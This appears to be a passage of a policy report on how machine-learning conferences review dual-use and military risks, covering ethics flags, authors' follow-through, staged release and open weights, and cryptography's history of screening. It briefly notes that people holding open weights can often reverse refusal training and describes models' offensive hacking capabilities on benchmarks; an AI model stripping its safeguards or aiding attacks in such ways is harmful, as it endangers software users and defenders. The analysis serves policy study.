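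Searching works best when authors have to use a particular word. Anyone who trains a model on a withdrawn dataset will normally name it, so searching for a list of dataset names catches most cases with few false alarms. Military use has no equivalent word, and "target" is useless as a search term because in machine learning it usually means the value a model should predict. "Weapon" and "armoured vehicle" would probably find the targeting paper, but that is the paper reviewers were most likely to notice without a search.

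The drone tracker would be a better test. If the paper included the word "surveillance", perhaps in a sentence on privacy, the 2022 search would have found it, and an ethics reviewer could then have asked who else wants to track people from the air. If it used only terms like "objects" and "aerial imagery", the search would have missed it. Adding "aerial" to the search terms would find it, but would also bring in papers on crops, glaciers and wind.

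## Do authors act on the risks that they or reviewers name?

Suppose a reviewer does flag the drone tracker because soldiers could use it to follow people. The group could add a paragraph acknowledging this risk and change nothing else. Or it could change the work, for example by giving the code only to rescue services, or by removing the function that finds a person again after they pass under trees. The added paragraph may tell readers about a use they hadn't thought of, but it leaves the tracker just as useful to an army. Only a change to the research or its release can make it less useful, and authors seem to make such changes much less often.

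### What became of 446 rejected papers

The most direct evidence comes from Nishi and colleagues, who compared flagged papers that had failed at ICLR with the versions that authors later made public. Reviewers there flagged 2,498 papers from 2022 to 2026, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn.

Later versions were hard to find because authors often change a paper's title, abstract or author list before resubmitting. The team searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, for variants of each title together with the authors' surnames and distinctive terms from the abstract. This produced 6,618 candidates. The team kept the 601 best matches, read both papers in each pair and concluded that 446 pairs were the same project.

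For each pair, they located the ethical concern in the original review and checked what had happened to the corresponding part of the paper. They classed changes to data, models, evaluations or experimental design as changes in method, and changes to consent, release, access, oversight or governance as changes in procedure. Four researchers sorted the papers and met regularly to keep their judgements consistent, but they do not report how often they agreed.

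| Change between the two versions | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None related to the flag | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34.3% |
| Methods and procedures | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

In 370 papers (83%), authors did not change the aspect of the research that had worried the reviewer. In the other 76 (17%), they removed information that identified people, obtained consent or approval from an institutional review board, added safety evaluations, or changed who could get the data.

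Most of these changes fix data or experiments, and a group can make them without giving up its project. Concerns about military use are harder to address. If the drone group blurred every face in its footage, its method would be just as useful to an army. Restricting release might make a difference, but Nishi and colleagues count changes to release together with changes to consent or oversight. They also do not break down the results by type of concern, so it is unknown how many of the 446 papers, if any, involved concerns about military use.

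### Is 17% a low figure?

The biggest gap in the study is the 1,411 papers that the team did not match with a later version. If authors give up a project because of a flag, there is no later version to find, so this method can't detect the strongest effect that ethics review could have. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge this. In theory, the share of the 1,857 that acted on a flag could be anywhere from 4%, if none of the missing groups changed anything, to 80%, if they all dropped their projects because of the flag.

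The true figure is probably much closer to 17% than to 80%. Researchers abandon weak papers for many reasons, and 1,100 of the 2,498 flagged papers were from 2026, so many of their authors may not have published a new version before the study appeared in September.

The study also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that ICLR accepted. Ethics review has the most power over accepted papers, because program chairs can make acceptance depend on a change. Leaving them out is another reason 17% may understate the effect of ethics review.

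The lack of a comparison group, by contrast, makes flags look more effective than they are. Researchers revise papers between conferences anyway, and some would have added a safety evaluation or an ethics approval without any flag. ICLR's reviews are public, so anyone with the time could trace rejected, unflagged papers on similar subjects and count the same kinds of change. If 10% of those papers had changed in these ways, flags would account for only about 7 of the 17 percentage points.

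Some authors were surely right to do nothing. If ICLR's flags were mistaken as often as those at NeurIPS in 2021, where both ethics reviewers dismissed about 35%, that would be about 156 of the 446. Assume, generously, that authors ignored every mistaken flag and that all 156 are therefore in the "none" row. Without them, 290 papers remain:

- 61 (21%) show no relevant change
- 153 (53%) changed mainly in wording
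- 76 (26%) changed in method or procedure

On these assumptions, most authors responded to a sound criticism, but usually with words rather than action. The true rate of mistaken flags at ICLR could be higher or lower than 35%. The 2026 round may have been especially bad, since ICLR was worried enough about reviewers having language models do their reviews that it ran two detectors on every review.

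How often research changes also depends on what reviewers request. In the public ethics reviews that Liu and colleagues read, requests for discussion were more common than recommendations to reduce a problem, which appeared in only 27% of reviews. An author who adds the requested discussion has complied fully, yet Nishi and colleagues would count the paper as changed mainly in wording. If ICLR's reviewers made similar requests, full compliance would have changed the research in only about a quarter of cases, which makes the 17% figure less damning. Conferences that want authors to change their research would first need reviewers to request such changes.

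This excuse does not apply to papers whose authors ignored a valid flag altogether. There may be from 61 to 217 of these, depending on how many flags were mistaken.

### Promises made under review

Nishi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the reviewers' leverage. Reviewers can still raise their scores during the discussion period, so authors have good reason to be accommodating in the rebuttal, their written reply to the reviews. Once ICLR has rejected the paper, those reviewers have no further say. Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often answered an ethical criticism at length, conceded part of it, and then left the concession out of the next version.

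The next reviewers rarely see the earlier reviews and may well not notice the problem themselves. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared the reviews that two NeurIPS committees wrote about the same papers and found that only about a third of one committee's points came up in any form in the other's reviews.

The histories also fit a simpler explanation, that many authors never accepted the criticism. In several rebuttals, authors treated the ethical concern as a dispute about the conventions of their discipline, or about background the reviewer should have known. In at least one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics gave the paper a 6, while reviewers who had not raised it gave 4 or 5. The ethical objection had hurt that paper less than the technical ones, so authors who wanted to succeed next time had good reason to work on the technical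 problems.

The two explanations have different implications. If authors drop concessions because nobody is watching, a conference could keep watching. If they drop them because they think the reviewer was wrong, closer supervision may only produce more reluctant paragraphs. Distinguishing the two would require many more interviews than the team managed, since they invited 25 authors and three accepted:

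- One described the later version as "mostly similar", with extra tables and metrics, and complained that reviewers kept objecting to text the group had already revised.
- Another cut out the disputed part, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists and recruited 5,000 participants for a further round of annotation.
- The third rewrote the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results essentially alone, and thought peer review was close to a "coin flip".

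Recruiting 5,000 people is a large change to the research, but the researcher who did it thought the central criticism was "really about my presentation". A paper can therefore change a great deal after a review without the reviewer having changed its authors' views on ethics.

The team quotes no remarks about military use from these interviews. Only four of the 25 histories were about harmful applications, where a military concern would most likely appear. The team picked the histories to cover a range of outcomes, so the number that changed is not evidence of how common change is.

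Authors whose papers were doing well seem to have been more agreeable. Liu and colleagues read 96 ethics reviews. Authors replied to 56 of them, and in every reply they were open to at least some of the suggestions. One group had used a collection of tiny images that its creators had withdrawn over ethical problems. They promised to replace it and said they had chosen it only because an earlier paper used it. Another group denied ignoring ethical issues but promised to discuss surveillance.

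Authors also defended their work, stressing its benefits in 15 replies and narrowing its recommended uses in 12. Ethics reviewers raised surveillance and other concerns about a system that recovers speech from video, and the authors replied that it could help people in noisy video calls and people who cannot speak. Those benefits may be real, but they do not make the system less attractive to an intelligence service.

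Authors agreed in all 56 replies, but this probably overstates how often authors agree in general. Nearly all the public reviews are of papers that NeurIPS accepted, authors replied before the decision was made, and 40 reviews got no reply. Liu and colleagues also studied what authors promised and did not check the final papers.

*Commitment Checklist* (Chen and Gurevych, 2026) provides a rough guide to how well authors keep promises of all kinds. Chen and Gurevych used language models to extract 84,739 promises from rebuttals at ICLR 2025 and check them against the papers' final versions. Authors had kept about 76% of them, compared with 73% at EMNLP 2024, a language-processing conference. The most common broken promises were to add experiments or comparisons. Promises to add discussion or limitations came second, making up 16.5% of the broken promises at ICLR, even though they are among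 the easiest to keep. Chen and Gurevych suggest that some authors leave out these additions to save space or to avoid drawing attention to weaknesses.

The real share of broken promises could be well above or below a quarter, because evaluators often disagree about whether an author has kept one. When the researchers tested the automatic judges against answers from human annotators, the judges accepted only 74% to 78% of the answers, and human evaluators accepted 73%. The study also isn't about ethics, but it suggests that authors keep most promises when preparing a paper for publication, even though hardly anyone checks. That fits the leverage explanation poorly, because reviewers lose their influence after acceptance as well. Authors may find it easier to make agreed changes in a final version than while rewriting a rejected paper for new readers.

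Conditional acceptance has the best record. In 2021, NeurIPS set ethical conditions for eight groups of authors, and all eight met them. The chairs had picked papers whose problems the authors could fix in time, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. But it shows that authors will make ethical changes when publication depends on them and somebody checks. Conditional acceptance could also work for the drone tracker, for instance by requiring controlled access to the code. It would help little with a targeting system, where the reviewer objects to the project's purpose.

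### Why researchers change course

Researchers sometimes give up projects because of the possible consequences, though peer review seems to have little to do with it. Do, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *That's important, but*, interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American research universities, nine of whom worked mainly in AI or a related area. All 20 thought it important to consider the unintended consequences of their research, but none did so as a regular part of their work. Ten admitted they did not spend enough time on the question, and four admitted they spent none.

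Some researchers changed their behaviour after something went wrong. Of the 18 who recalled unintended consequences of their own research after testing or releasing it, 13 described how the experience affected later decisions. Some adjusted the project or consulted experts, and three ended a project or dropped an idea.

The prompts came from users, colleagues, advisers and the public. One doctoral student changed research topic after reading Reddit comments about a video of the project. Another proposed an idea early in the doctorate that the adviser rejected because it could be misused. Nishi and colleagues could not see decisions like these. If they are typical, some of the 1,411 missing papers may well be projects that authors abandoned on ethical grounds, but few of them because of a conference reviewer.

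The sample is small, and people who agree to such an interview probably care more than average about the subject. They also described their own conduct, which they may have remembered as better than it was. Both biases make it more striking that nobody claimed to look ahead routinely.

One interview deals directly with defence. A doctoral student had worked on a computer vision project that made spying easier for the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's eavesdropping agency. The student had not anticipated this, but came to terms with it because "that is kind of why they were funding us", and did nothing about it afterwards. The student would probably have answered a question about military use honestly, but the answer would not have changed the project.

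Timing is part of the problem. One participant thought that ethics statements make researchers consider consequences "when they are writing" instead of when they design a study. Institutional review boards get involved earlier and can withhold permission, which seems to make a difference. In *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* (2026), a paper on ethics approval in data visualisation, the researchers recall that ethics review once forced them to replace an online study of graphic content with an in-person one. They also cite clinical research in which boards asked for changes to consent forms and to how a trial was run.

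Some of the computer scientists whom Do and colleagues interviewed wrongly assumed that these boards would also warn them about harm to society. The US federal rule that governs the boards bars them from considering such harm. A group could therefore get approval for a drone experiment with volunteers, take the approval as a sign that the project was ethically sound, and never discuss its possible military use with anyone.

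Disclosure is also difficult when authors discover harms after publication. Two participants in this position wanted to tell readers, but found that they could not revise the paper without retracting it or adding substantial new work. Militaries often adopt research, including general methods, years after publication. Authors who learn that an army has adapted their training technique may be willing to disclose this but have nowhere in the published paper to do so.

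### When authors name the risk themselves

The 2021 NeurIPS papers give little sign that authors act more readily on dangers they identify themselves than on those a stranger points out. About a third of the accepted papers (768) discussed their possible effects on society, and Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231 of these discussions. Authors proposed a way to reduce a harm in 26 (11%) and had put one into practice in only five (2.2%). In one of the five, the authors worried about the energy used to train large models and pointed to their own more efficient algorithm, which they might well have developed for speed alone.

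In 33 of the 231 passages, authors attributed the harm to adversarial or malicious users. These harms ranged from faked videos to biochemical weapons. Other authors left the problem to future research, or to whoever applied the method, often with a vague appeal for caution.

Blaming malicious users doesn't fit military work well, because most armies act within the law and regard their own purposes as good. Liu and colleagues recommend that authors also consider harm from well-intentioned users, and point out that this needs a different remedy. Authors might restrict access to their code to keep it from criminals, whereas well-intentioned users need to know a system's limitations. For the drone tracker, that would mean publishing how often it confuses one person with another, which might stop an officer from trusting it too much. This information might also help the officer use the tracker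 more effectively, so an author who objects to any military use would not consider publishing it a mitigation.

Computer security is a useful comparison because researchers there can hardly miss that others might misuse their work. Armed forces want some of the same tools as criminals, but the two studies below cover misuse in general, without separating out military use.

For *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), Lent, Galinkin and colleagues read 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on the security of language-processing systems. Forty-one of the papers did not discuss ethics. Misuse came up in 37% of the 80, and dual use, which the team recorded separately, came up in none. Computer security researchers normally tell the makers of a system about a weakness before publishing it, but no authors in this set reported doing so.

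This silence is not always negligence. Researchers mostly tested older or home-made models, for which there may be nobody to notify. Authors may also have notified a company without mentioning it in the paper. But some authors denied that their work carried any risk, particularly if they were proposing a defence. In another defence paper, though, the authors warned that attackers could study the defence to get around it.

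Lent and colleagues report in a footnote that some authors worked at institutions associated with the military or the defence industry, but they did not count these authors or look into funding. No paper in the sample discussed dual use, including those from defence institutions. The team also considered the checklist in *Thorny Roses*, which asks authors whether anyone could put their work to military use, and concluded that in language security the answer will typically be yes. Since nearly everyone would give the same answer, the question can't show reviewers which papers need attention. It would have to ask which use, by whom, and what the authors have done about it.

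In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2025, revised 2026) examined whether authors act on the risks they name. They audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 on AI agents for offensive security, which test computer networks by attacking them. Of these papers, 35 came from an index of published research and 19 were preprints. One researcher scored every paper on 11 aspects of ethics reporting. Two language models then scored the papers again, and both researchers reviewed the disagreements.

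Authors recognised the dual use of their system in 31 papers (57%) and reported a concrete countermeasure in eight (15%). These included notifying a vendor about a newly found flaw, restricting access to the code for safety reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to this kind of agent. Happe and Cito describe this as a gap of roughly four to one.

Of the 31 papers that recognised dual use, seven (23%) reported a concrete countermeasure, compared with one of the 23 that did not (4%). This suggests that authors who name a risk are more likely to act on it, but the numbers are so small that the difference could easily be due to chance. The difference is clearer if general security advice also counts, at 52% against 9%. However, such advice is only text, and an author writing an ethics section may add a sentence on misuse and another on good security practice at the same time.

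Authors who recognised dual use released their code or the instructions for their agents more often (19 of 31 papers, 61%) than those who did not (eight of 23, 35%). Perhaps deciding to publish code makes authors think about who will download it. Readers could not infer from a frank paragraph on misuse that the authors had been cautious about releasing their systems.

The 15% figure covers only what authors reported. In 23 papers (43%), they did not mention whether the code was available, and some may have withheld it out of caution. Happe and Cito calculated that if all of them had, and if general advice also counted as a countermeasure, 38 papers (70%) would have included some protective step. The actual share lies somewhere between 15% and 70%, and authors could have narrowed that range by stating whether they had withheld code.

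By contrast, 91% of the papers described measures to protect the researchers' own experiment, such as running the agent in an isolated network. Peer review checks experiments, so authors are used to explaining how they kept one under control. They have much less practice explaining what happens once other people have the system. The drone group would probably also explain carefully how it protected its volunteers and say much less about later users.

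Peer review did not visibly improve the discussion of ethics. Preprints discussed ethics and dual use about one and a half times as often as published papers did, but with so few papers the difference could be due to chance. Page limits may explain part of the difference, since preprints have none.

The audit can't show whether ethics rules work. Six major security conferences had ethics requirements in 2026 and reserved the right to reject papers that ignored them, but most of the 54 papers are older than those requirements, so in most cases nobody had required their authors to report countermeasures. Happe and Cito predict that the gap will persist, since authors can satisfy most of the new requirements by documenting risks. They have published their scoring guide, so anyone could use it to test that prediction on papers written under the new rules.

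## Does staged release keep results from military users?

Authors can limit who gets their research without changing it. The drone group could publish its paper but share the trained weights only with rescue services, or wait a year before posting the code. Staged release, the best-known way to limit access, has delayed outsiders by days or months in the cases with public evidence. It does even less to restrain a developer's own government, which may be a customer.

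### From full publication to withholding

Authors have several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing, and they can combine them.

| Option | What outsiders get | Main weakness against a military user |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Paper, code, data and weights | Any army can use all of it |
| Open weights | A model to download, run and adapt | Nobody can recall the copies |
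| Delayed release | Everything, but later, often starting with weaker versions | Others may reproduce the result first |
| Access on application | Files, after a check on who is asking and why | Applicants can lie, and files can leak |
| Hosted access | Answers from a model on the developer's servers | The developer may accept military customers |
| Withheld details | A finding without its most dangerous parts | A skilled team may fill the gap |

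People often call a model "open source" when only its weights are public. In *Open Language Models* (2026), Lambert reserves the term for releases that also include the training data and code. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases included the training data information that the formal definition requires. The difference matters much more to a scientist who wants to replicate a model than to an army, which can run and adapt a model with the weights alone.

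Hosted access gives developers the most control, short of keeping a model private. They can watch for misuse, ban users, improve safeguards and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that developers lose these options permanently once they publish the weights. They can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily.

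Restricted access also fails if somebody leaks the files. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### GPT-2

The best-known staged release began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It came in four sizes, from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI at first published only the smallest. OpenAI's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), explains that the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI published the second size in May, the third in August and the largest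 in November.

The delay was meant to buy time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) lists three uses for it: testing the model for bias, preparing for misuse, and letting society get used to such programs. OpenAI also gave four outside research groups early access, in some cases under a non-commercial legal agreement. Their work, and OpenAI's own, produced some useful findings:

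- Researchers at Cornell University showed people fake news stories picked from the model's best output. People found those from the second-smallest version credible about 66% of the time. The two larger versions scored about 75%, much the same as real articles from The New York Times.
- A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing, and found that it picked up each ideology fairly quickly.
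- OpenAI built a detector that recognised text from the largest version with about 95% accuracy.

OpenAI also monitored online forums and found people talking about misuse, but hardly anyone with the skill to attempt it. It saw no large-scale misuse in the nine months.

None of this is strong evidence about armed forces. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential misusers into people with little skill, people who could program moderately well, and well-resourced groups such as state-sponsored ones. They thought the last group had the most means and motive to misuse GPT-2, but admitted it was the hardest to observe. They expected staged release to affect mainly the first two groups, and knew that several governments had already experimented with GPT-2. OpenAI therefore did not expect the delay to hold back a capable state.

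Others could also end the delay by building a similar model themselves. A student in Munich rebuilt GPT-2 but decided against publishing after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that replication was possible. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that motivated groups could replicate the larger versions because OpenAI had already described and released a smaller one.

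Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, criticized the policy. She saw no evidence that GPT-2 was as dangerous as OpenAI suggested and accused the company of being the opposite of open. Researchers who built a similar model called GROVER argued that publishing strong text generators helps people defend against them, because the best detector of a model's fake text is the model itself. OpenAI's tests partly contradicted this, because a detector based on a different kind of model did better than one based on GPT-2.

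Anandkumar's side has the stronger argument about immediate danger, because OpenAI found little misuse. But a successful delay would also have led to little misuse, and there was no comparison case in which OpenAI published everything in February.

The same dispute returned in 2026, when Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos was too powerful for general release (Shah, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, 2026). Sceptics replied that Anthropic was exaggerating, and some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did equally well on a range of hacking tests (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026).

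### Publishing a weapons risk without the details

Delaying release suits a model that will be harmless enough in a year. Some results will never be safe to publish in full, though authors may still want to warn people about them. One example is the 2022 paper *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, by Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, which is on the reading list of the NeurIPS Code of Ethics.

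A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons invited an American drug-discovery company to a conference on the misuse of new technology. The company normally used its software to look for medicines and avoid poisons. As an experiment for the conference, its researchers used the software to look for poisons instead. In under six hours it generated about 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of the substances. They published an outline of the experiment and kept the candidates private.

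"Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery" is much better disclosure than a sentence about possible misuse. It describes a specific military use, the design of chemical weapons, and shows that it is feasible. The researchers also told people who work on defence against such weapons. Keeping the candidate molecules private denied a shortcut to readers with little expertise. It probably did little to hinder a state with its own chemists, who could learn from the published finding that the approach works. The researchers recognised that they could delete the candidates but not the knowledge of how to generate them.

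Their solution depends on separating the dangerous details from the rest. The drone group can't do that easily, because its paper has no list of targets to leave out, and the tracking method an army would want is also the paper's scientific contribution.

### The NeurIPS release clause

NeurIPS expects authors who release models with "a high risk for misuse or dual-use" to include safeguards that allow controlled use. Its one example is requiring users to accept a code of conduct before they get access. The NeurIPS Code does not define high risk, so authors judge for themselves whether the clause applies.

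Releasing a model under terms of use is a weak safeguard against armed forces. They can ignore the terms and still use the model, as Chinese military researchers did when they adapted Meta's Llama. Armed forces that comply may also qualify for access unless the terms expressly exclude military use.

Elsewhere in the Code, NeurIPS pushes authors towards openness. It asks those who release research materials to include what outsiders need to understand, scrutinise and audit the work, such as code, weights and training settings. It also requires enough information to reproduce the results.

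Authors can usually satisfy both demands with some effort. The reproducibility rule lets them supply code, data, weights "and/or" a description of the computing resources, so it does not strictly require public weights. The drone group could publish its error rates and give its weights only to researchers who apply to check the results. But this takes more work, and other researchers are more likely to build on a method they can download immediately, so authors who are unsure whether their model is high-risk have an incentive to decide that it isn't.

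The conflict is harder to resolve for the training paper, whose main result is a cheaper method for adapting language models. If the paper describes the method well enough for another university to reproduce it, an army's engineers can reproduce it too, and they don't have to accept a code of conduct to read the paper.

### Who decides, and who checks

For the most capable models, companies decide on release without involving a conference. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in its own post, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced its latest open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on its blog. Academic authors also decide for themselves, often when they post a preprint, before any ethics reviewer can recommend restricting access.

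*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral "staged release board", or federal auditors, decide who gets early access to a model. The main purpose was to make audits more independent, because auditors who depend on a developer for access may hesitate to publish unflattering results. A board could also address military concerns by refusing access to armed forces, but federal auditors would find it hard to refuse their own government.

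No major conference appears to check routinely whether authors released a model as they described. NeurIPS relies on people to notice breaches of its Code and report them to an email hotline.

Outsiders could do a rough check, because NeurIPS publishes the checklist with each accepted paper. They could open the download pages for papers whose authors claim to have safeguards and count how many let anyone download the weights without agreeing to terms. Nobody seems to have published such a count.

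### How long a delay lasts

Holding back a model is no longer useful once somebody publishes an equally good one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long that takes by comparing models on an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score.

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until someone publishes a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI used a different index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

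The lag in hacking ability is longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI by Lee and Barry, measured it for GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July, AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI tested an earlier GLM model, which matched closed models about four months older on 70 short tasks and nearly seven months older on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

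These figures are only indirect evidence about staged release. Developers of open models may trail because they have less money and computing power, regardless of what other developers withhold. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The figures do suggest that an army using the best free model instead of the best commercial one loses roughly a few months of progress.

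A delay of a few months may not matter to some armies. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and the paper on ChatBIT, a Chinese adaptation of it for military intelligence, appeared in June 2024. ChatBIT's developers used a version with 13 billion parameters, though Meta offered one with 70 billion. If a model that was nearly a year old and much smaller than the largest was good enough for them, a three-month delay would probably have made no difference.

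A few months' delay is valuable in hacking, so Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* goes too far there in concluding from such progress that arguing over restricted access has become pointless. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders with the best closed models to find and fix flaws before everyone else has similar tools. Defenders need that time. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, by October GLM-5.3 could turn fixes that Firefox's developers had published, but not yet shipped to users, into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

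Z.ai also staged its release of GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in mid-August Z.ai was giving access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. Lambert's timeline of open models lists the model under August, so the partners had at most a few weeks' head start.

Preparation time helps less against most other military uses. A software company can patch a browser in days, but people whom a drone can follow have no comparable fix. A delay might give lawmakers time to restrict such drones, although they would need far longer than three months.

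### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers can also weaken a model before they release it. Moonshot staged the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, offering hosted access from 23 October and promising the weights by 4 November, and also removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training.

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model becoming better at exploiting software flaws as training went on, though nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the skill to security content in the general training data and to security exercises in a later, trial-and-error stage. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding exercises.

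Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts at each. A version trained without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. Kimi K3, the model's predecessor, solved 33.3%, and a rival open model from DeepSeek 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

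The removals had a modest effect. The new model improved on Kimi K3 by about 48 percentage points with them and would have improved by about 57 without them, so Moonshot gave up roughly a sixth of the gain.

Government tests point the same way. They had found the earlier Kimi K3 well behind the most capable American models. In a simulated 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, while they reached step 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards agency. By December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) had reported that the new model matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks, despite the removals. Neither model completed the hardest network. About five months after Anthropic introduced Mythos 5, anyone could download a model with similar ability on these tests.

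AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot's aim of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit rises as closed models improve, so a developer with the same rule can publish increasingly dangerous open models.

The removals also concerned hacking, so they did little to stop an army from using the model to sort intelligence reports or plan supply routes. An army could also try to restore the hacking skill by training the model on its own data, much as ChatBIT's developers trained Llama on military dialogues. How much work that would take with Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open question, and testing it would be very useful.

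### The developer's own government

Staged release favours some users over others, and governments are often among those favoured. While most people waited for the larger versions of GPT-2, OpenAI discussed the risks with policymakers in defence and intelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about new cryptographic weaknesses before announcing in December 2026 that they had restricted access to them. Consulting governments is a sensible way to get expert advice, but it would not stop the people consulted from using the work.

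Closed weights offer little protection against military use. Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, reportedly ran Claude during the war with Iran, although Anthropic has never published Claude's weights. Keeping the weights private let Anthropic choose its customers, and it accepted the Pentagon as one.

Moonshot's test implies that the company also trained a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro with the hacking skills intact. There is no public sign that it has shared this version with Chinese officials. But Moonshot's promise covers only the weights it publishes, so sharing the stronger version with the government would not break that promise.

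Export controls work in a similar way. In October China proposed to ban exports of AI technology that generates and alters malware, and to restrict exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. AsiaOne reports that the draft mentions the danger to China's own defence industry and government systems. An export ban would leave Chinese agencies free to use the same tools at home.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what an author wants. Someone who supports national defence may think a release has worked well if it gives their own army a few months' lead over its rivals. A pacifist would have to refuse to supply the military, and even that has limits, since Palantir now supplies Project Maven in Google's place.

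An academic group has less choice than a company if the army paid for the research. A defence ministry can require the code as a condition of the grant, and would then have the drone tracker even if the group strictly controlled public access. Conference rules on release do not address this. Authors could state in one sentence which parts of the work their funder has received.

### The case for openness

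Open release has large benefits for people outside the military. AISI, which studies the dangers of these models, lists several. Users can run an open model without sending their data to a company. They can adapt it, and its developer can't change it or take it away. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, is possible only with the weights. Moonshot argues that open models also help organisations check old software that few experts look at. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, describes farmers in East Africa who use a phone without a signal to diagnose disease in cassava leaves.

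A stronger argument is that restrictions rarely stop powerful states, as the evidence from GPT-2 to Maven suggests. These states can buy hosted access, build their own models or wait a few months. Restrictions often stop students, small companies and independent researchers instead. Some of those researchers might have found out how often a targeting model mistakes a tractor for a tank. If states will have the technology either way, withholding it mainly hinders people who could criticize how states use it.

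This argument is convincing for general methods and for models already close to what anyone can download. It is weaker for the targeting paper, where a ready-made model could save a poorly equipped army or militia years of work, and where independent researchers could test error rates under a confidential agreement. It also depends on the few months of delay having no value, which is wrong for hacking tools.

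For the drone tracker, access on application is probably the best compromise. Rescue services and researchers could get the weights, and an army without its own computer vision experts would have to lie to get them. A well-equipped army could build its own version from the paper, so restricted access would slow only some military users. If the group is unsure, it has good reason to start with restricted access, because it can release the weights later but can't withdraw them once they're public.

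## How have cryptography and biology screened papers for security risks?

Decades before NeurIPS had an ethics review, cryptographers had to decide what was safe to publish, and so did biologists who study dangerous microbes. In both fields, people with security expertise read some papers before publication, and there is some record of how many they questioned.

### The NSA and the code researchers

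Until the mid-1970s, governments did most of the serious work on codes. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a paper whose principles underlie modern encryption. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, considered their technique classified, although it accepted that they had not used secret material.

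In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers shortly before a symposium where Hellman's Stanford group would speak. He warned that publishing papers on codes might break the law on arms exports. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists discovered that he worked for the NSA. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal, but advised two graduate students not to present their papers because a long court case would be harder on them than on a tenured professor. Hellman gave the talks with the students beside him on stage, and the government took no action. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the research. According to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

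Hellman had already tried to avoid trouble by asking the NSA which topics to stay away from, but its staff would not tell him. Authors who want to cooperate can't follow a secret list of sensitive topics, but publishing the list would help foreign governments decide what to investigate.

Officials could also legally order inventors to keep their work secret. When George Davida of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee sought a patent on an encryption device, the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no reasons, no end date and no route of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. The Patent Office withdrew both orders in 1978 after public protests.

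The NSA also reviewed cryptography research at the grant stage. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American academic research, let the agency comment on proposals in the field. In 1980 Inman objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, and invited both to discuss NSA funding instead. The NSF funded them anyway, but Adleman had to report any result that might need classifying and delay publishing it for up to 60 days while officials decided.

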